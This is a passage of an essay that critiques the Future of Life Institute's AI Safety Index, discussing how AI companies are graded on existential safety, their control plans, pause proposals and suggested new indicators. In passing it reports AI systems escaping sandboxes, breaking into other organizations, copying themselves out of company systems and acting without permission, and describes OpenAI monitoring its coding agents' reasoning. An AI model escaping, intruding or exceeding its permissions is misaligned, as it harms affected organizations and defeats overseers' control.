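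Averaging can also hide disagreement. The institute seems to round down, since Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 became a C+ although a B- starts at 2.7. An F would therefore cover everything below 0.7. If two reviewers gave a company an F and a third gave it a C, the average would be 0.67, and the company would get the same F as one that all three had failed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell these cases apart.

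The Future of Life Institute publishes the index about twice a year, but on December 2, 2026, its website still listed the summer edition as the latest. The grades therefore predate the escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes, OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence, and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into other organizations.

### The evidence on existential safety

The domain has four indicators. The first is whether a company has published a concrete strategy for managing catastrophic risks from AI that is as capable as people or more so. The institute wants criteria for halting development, an account of who would govern such systems, and a technical plan that is highly likely to solve the control problem. It found no company with an explicit public strategy for ensuring control, and no quantitative safety plan, meaning one that bounds the chance that control will fail.

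It is reasonable to ask for such a bound on a model that a company is about to release. For superintelligence, a company might have no honest way to calculate one, and explaining why would be better evidence of inquiry than inventing a number. The grading scale doesn't account for that answer. An A requires "quantitative safeguards," and an F means that a company has no credible strategy or makes a catastrophe more likely. The scale also gives no credit for being open about what a plan leaves out. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan openly leaves superintelligence for later, and the company got a slightly lower grade than Anthropic and OpenAI.

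The second indicator concerns companies' internal use of their own models, which may begin before release and which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI had published a fairly detailed account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. A model reads the full record of what the agents do, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai had published no monitoring plan, though Z.ai told the institute that it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity.

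For the third indicator, the institute counted publications from 2023 through May 2026 on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4. The other four companies had none. The first three produced about 90 percent of the total.

A count of publications is only a rough guide to inquiry. One paper showing that a popular method fails can rule out more possibilities than ten papers that each improve a test score. The count also excludes model cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results, so it omits any alarming result that a company reports only there. Still, it is hard to see how a company with no publications could show outsiders that it has investigated the question.

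The fourth indicator is support for outside researchers. Google DeepMind runs a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no such programs, but they let anyone download models and study them. DeepSeek also releases checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. These companies make it easier for other people to study AI control and could cite the findings, but they learn from that research only if they read it.

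According to the institute, reviewers placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the index to judge inquiry. But one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate," and another objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention." The second objection is sound, but a company that can't detect a misaligned model will struggle to know whether it has prevented one.

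Meta received an F, though reviewers credited it with starting to engage with the subject. In April 2026 it added loss of control to its safety framework, with two scenarios in which critical safeguards fail. It also listed other dangers, such as AI that copies itself out of the company's systems, but made no binding commitment to assess them. In the same revision, Meta replaced its rule to stop development at the most dangerous level of capability with one to "Develop with Mitigations."

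### Dismissal, alarm and silence

The five remaining companies failed the domain for different reasons. Mistral, a French developer, is the most dismissive. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "about creating God," and that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in AGI. In another interview that year, he called the discussion of existential risk ill defined and short of scientific evidence. In February 2026 he told Le Monde that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics," which some large companies use to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors.

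Mensch's comparison with atheism is apt because he is expressing disbelief, not agnosticism. The five marks still apply. Suspicion about other companies' motives isn't evidence that people will keep control. Large companies might well exaggerate a danger for profit, but the danger could still be real, and a smaller competitor has its own reasons to play it down. His complaint about the lack of evidence is better because it can be checked. He could say what he would have expected to see if the danger were real, and whether the break-ins and escapes of 2026 count.

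The problem at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is almost the reverse. Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all," and the index quotes him as saying that in the long term AI will be in charge, "not humans." Someone who believes that thinks AI can't be controlled in the long run, so he isn't agnostic on the question. Yet the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company has a risk framework from August 2025 with some numerical thresholds, but no procedure that ties crossing one to a release decision. This was also the first time xAI didn't answer the survey. Musk's remarks aren't the company's official position, but he can make the company act on them.

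DeepSeek says very little. The institute found no strategy, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a conference that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because of jobs. DeepSeek may not be free to say more, since the index cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had instructed the company not to talk to the media without approval.

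Silence is weak evidence when a speaker might stay silent whether or not they have inquired. In the earlier illustration of a mark that is easy to produce, its absence lowered the probability of inquiry from 0.5 to 0.25. If, because of official restrictions, only 10 percent of companies that had inquired showed the mark, along with 5 percent of those that hadn't, its absence would lower the probability only to 0.49. The lack of safety papers is more informative than Liang's reticence, because DeepSeek evidently can publish technical work.

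Alibaba Cloud has published four safety papers, and reviewers praised it for disclosing its models' tendencies toward misalignment. They also thought it properly handled an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission. Alibaba therefore has evidence that bears on the question of control, but it hasn't stated a position on that question.

Of the five, only Z.ai comes close to saying "we don't know." Asked in the survey whether it had a plan to keep the AGI it is trying to build controllable, safe and beneficial, Z.ai answered that it had an internal plan but hadn't published it because the field was developing rapidly and "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions." The company didn't say what the uncertainties were, what would resolve them, or what it had ruled out. Uncertainty is also a poor reason to keep a plan private, since other researchers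 might be able to reduce it if they could see the plan.

Z.ai's agnosticism may have grounds that the company hasn't disclosed. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which suggests that he takes the question seriously. But the company's safety team has ten or more technical staff who work on immediate problems, such as stopping users from bypassing safeguards. Z.ai could provide some evidence of inquiry by publishing a version of the plan without the sensitive details.

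### Leaving safety to the regulator

The index criticizes Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for deferring entirely to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity." The Existential Safety grading sheets don't quote any of the three companies saying that it is leaving the matter to regulators, so this is a plausible interpretation of their behavior rather than a position they have stated. It raises the question of whether waiting for the government is a defensible position.

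There is a good case for deference, because a developer shouldn't decide alone how much risk the public bears, and a legal duty can be firmer than a promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A company that breaks China's binding rules on AI can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and can lose its license. The institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to honor their own voluntary commitments or draft rules.

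But deferring to a regulator works only if the regulator has guidance to offer. According to the index, China had no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addressed the risks of the most advanced AI. A 2025 policy document says that AI must always remain under human control, but adopting that goal doesn't give a company a method for reaching it.

Deference can also become circular. A regulator needs test results to write sensible rules, and developers are best placed to produce those results. If the regulator waits for evidence from developers while they wait for its guidance, neither investigates. A developer that defers therefore has to name a regulator it has reason to trust and give that regulator the evidence it needs.

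Z.ai partly meets this standard. It told the institute that it has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Z.ai's policy counts in favor of its deference, but the company would also have to run tests that could reveal a loss of control.

"Ungrounded agnosticism" is probably the wrong label for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Neither company's public documents show it considering long-run control and withholding judgment, so both are closer to Friedman's null state, which is having no attitude toward the question.

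### Calls for a pause, with conditions

The leading developers have been much more vocal. Anthropic called for the option of a pause on June 4, 2026, the day after the institute sent its evidence to the reviewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports that the company's research institute planned to explore the idea with others. Four days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, proposed an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI projects, including by "slowing frontier development when needed." According to the index, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause. At Davos in January, he said the world would be in "uncharted territory" after AGI, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

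The institute points out that each of these calls depends on what others do. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms, and none of the three companies has promised to go first. If five companies had to agree, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be about 33 percent. The condition isn't unreasonable, but it allows every company to support a pause while expecting never to have to pause.

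According to the institute, the proposals also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. A company that says it is uncertain about control could at least suggest a trigger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the post that contained the call, reports several measurements that might be used for one. In one test, Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a person had gone off track and asked its models what they would have done next. In November 2025 its best model made a better choice than the person 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64 percent. The test doesn't show that the models have better judgment overall, because the person had done poorly in every session, but it shows that Anthropic can track how close AI is to directing research. The company could name a level at which it thinks everyone should stop.

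Critics doubted that the companies meant it. Outlook Business quotes Gary Marcus as saying that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take." It also quotes David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, as complaining that the company warns of catastrophe and then races ahead. A similar criticism could be made of OpenAI, because Altman and Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals. They argued that alignment research needs such a system. They may be right, but the system would also speed up the development they might want to slow. Krueger welcomed the gestures toward a pause in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website, but said that chief executives still weren't telling people how urgent the risk is.

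### How the index compares with the five marks

The index is strongest on conduct, the fifth mark. Reviewers had evidence on what companies test, what they monitor, how they lobby, and whether they keep their promises. The index partly covers the fourth mark, because the institute looks for criteria that would make a company halt, but not for findings that would change the company's position. It touches on the second mark with a count of papers, but doesn't cover what those papers rule out.

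The Index largely omits the other two. None of its four Existential Safety indicators distinguishes between control being possible in principle, possible with known methods, and possible in time, and none assesses whether a company has answered the best arguments against its view.

The survey question on whether a company has a plan to keep AGI controllable has a related gap. The choices amount to "no," "no, but we're working on it," "yes, internally," and "yes, publicly." None of these fits a company that has studied the question and can't tell whether any plan would work. It would have to choose "no," the same answer as a company that has never thought about it.

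The index also rewards concern in itself. One indicator covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders talk about catastrophic risks. An audit of inquiry has to be able to give a good grade to a company that investigates thoroughly and concludes that the danger is small. Such a company would have less reason to issue warnings, so it could lose points on this indicator for reporting what it found.

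The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, campaigns on the risks of AI and intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies, according to its two-page summary. Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute itself: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence. A company could have good reasons to reject the prohibition that statement calls for and still know a great deal about control. The institute left the grading to outsiders and published the evidence they saw, which helps guard against bias. It could add another safeguard by recruiting a few reviewers who think the risk is small, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for its adversarial collaboration.

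The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It says that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor strategy. The index is therefore better evidence of what companies have shown than of what they know, and an F could mean that a company has no plan or that it has a good one it hasn't published.

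Two other projects, both narrower in scope than the index, cover some of the same topics. AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracks what the leading developers do to avert catastrophic risks, but was last updated in September 2025, according to the index. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify, analyze, treat and govern risks, and updated its ratings in July 2026. Neither project is a fully independent check on the index, because the institute based its count of safety papers on Stein-Perlman's list and took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI. Low ratings for a company from all three would therefore not be three separate findings.

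### Three indicators to add

The institute could turn the index into a test of inquiry by adding three indicators. A few more survey questions could cover most of them.

1. **The question and its grounds.** The company says which question about control it is unsure of, or sure of, and cites at least one result that rules something out. Reviewers grade how much the result excludes, whichever way it points.
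2. **The opposing case.** The company summarizes the best arguments that control will succeed and that it will fail, and says why neither has settled the matter for it, or why one has. People who hold each view then judge whether the summary is fair.
3. **A finding that would change its mind.** The company names a result it could plausibly see within two years, and says what it would conclude and do. Later editions report whether the result arrived and whether the company kept its word.

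Z.ai's survey answer would score close to zero on all three. Mistral could raise its score by publishing evidence for Mensch's view, without becoming more worried. OpenAI's 2023 promise to solve alignment within four years would have scored well on the third at the time.
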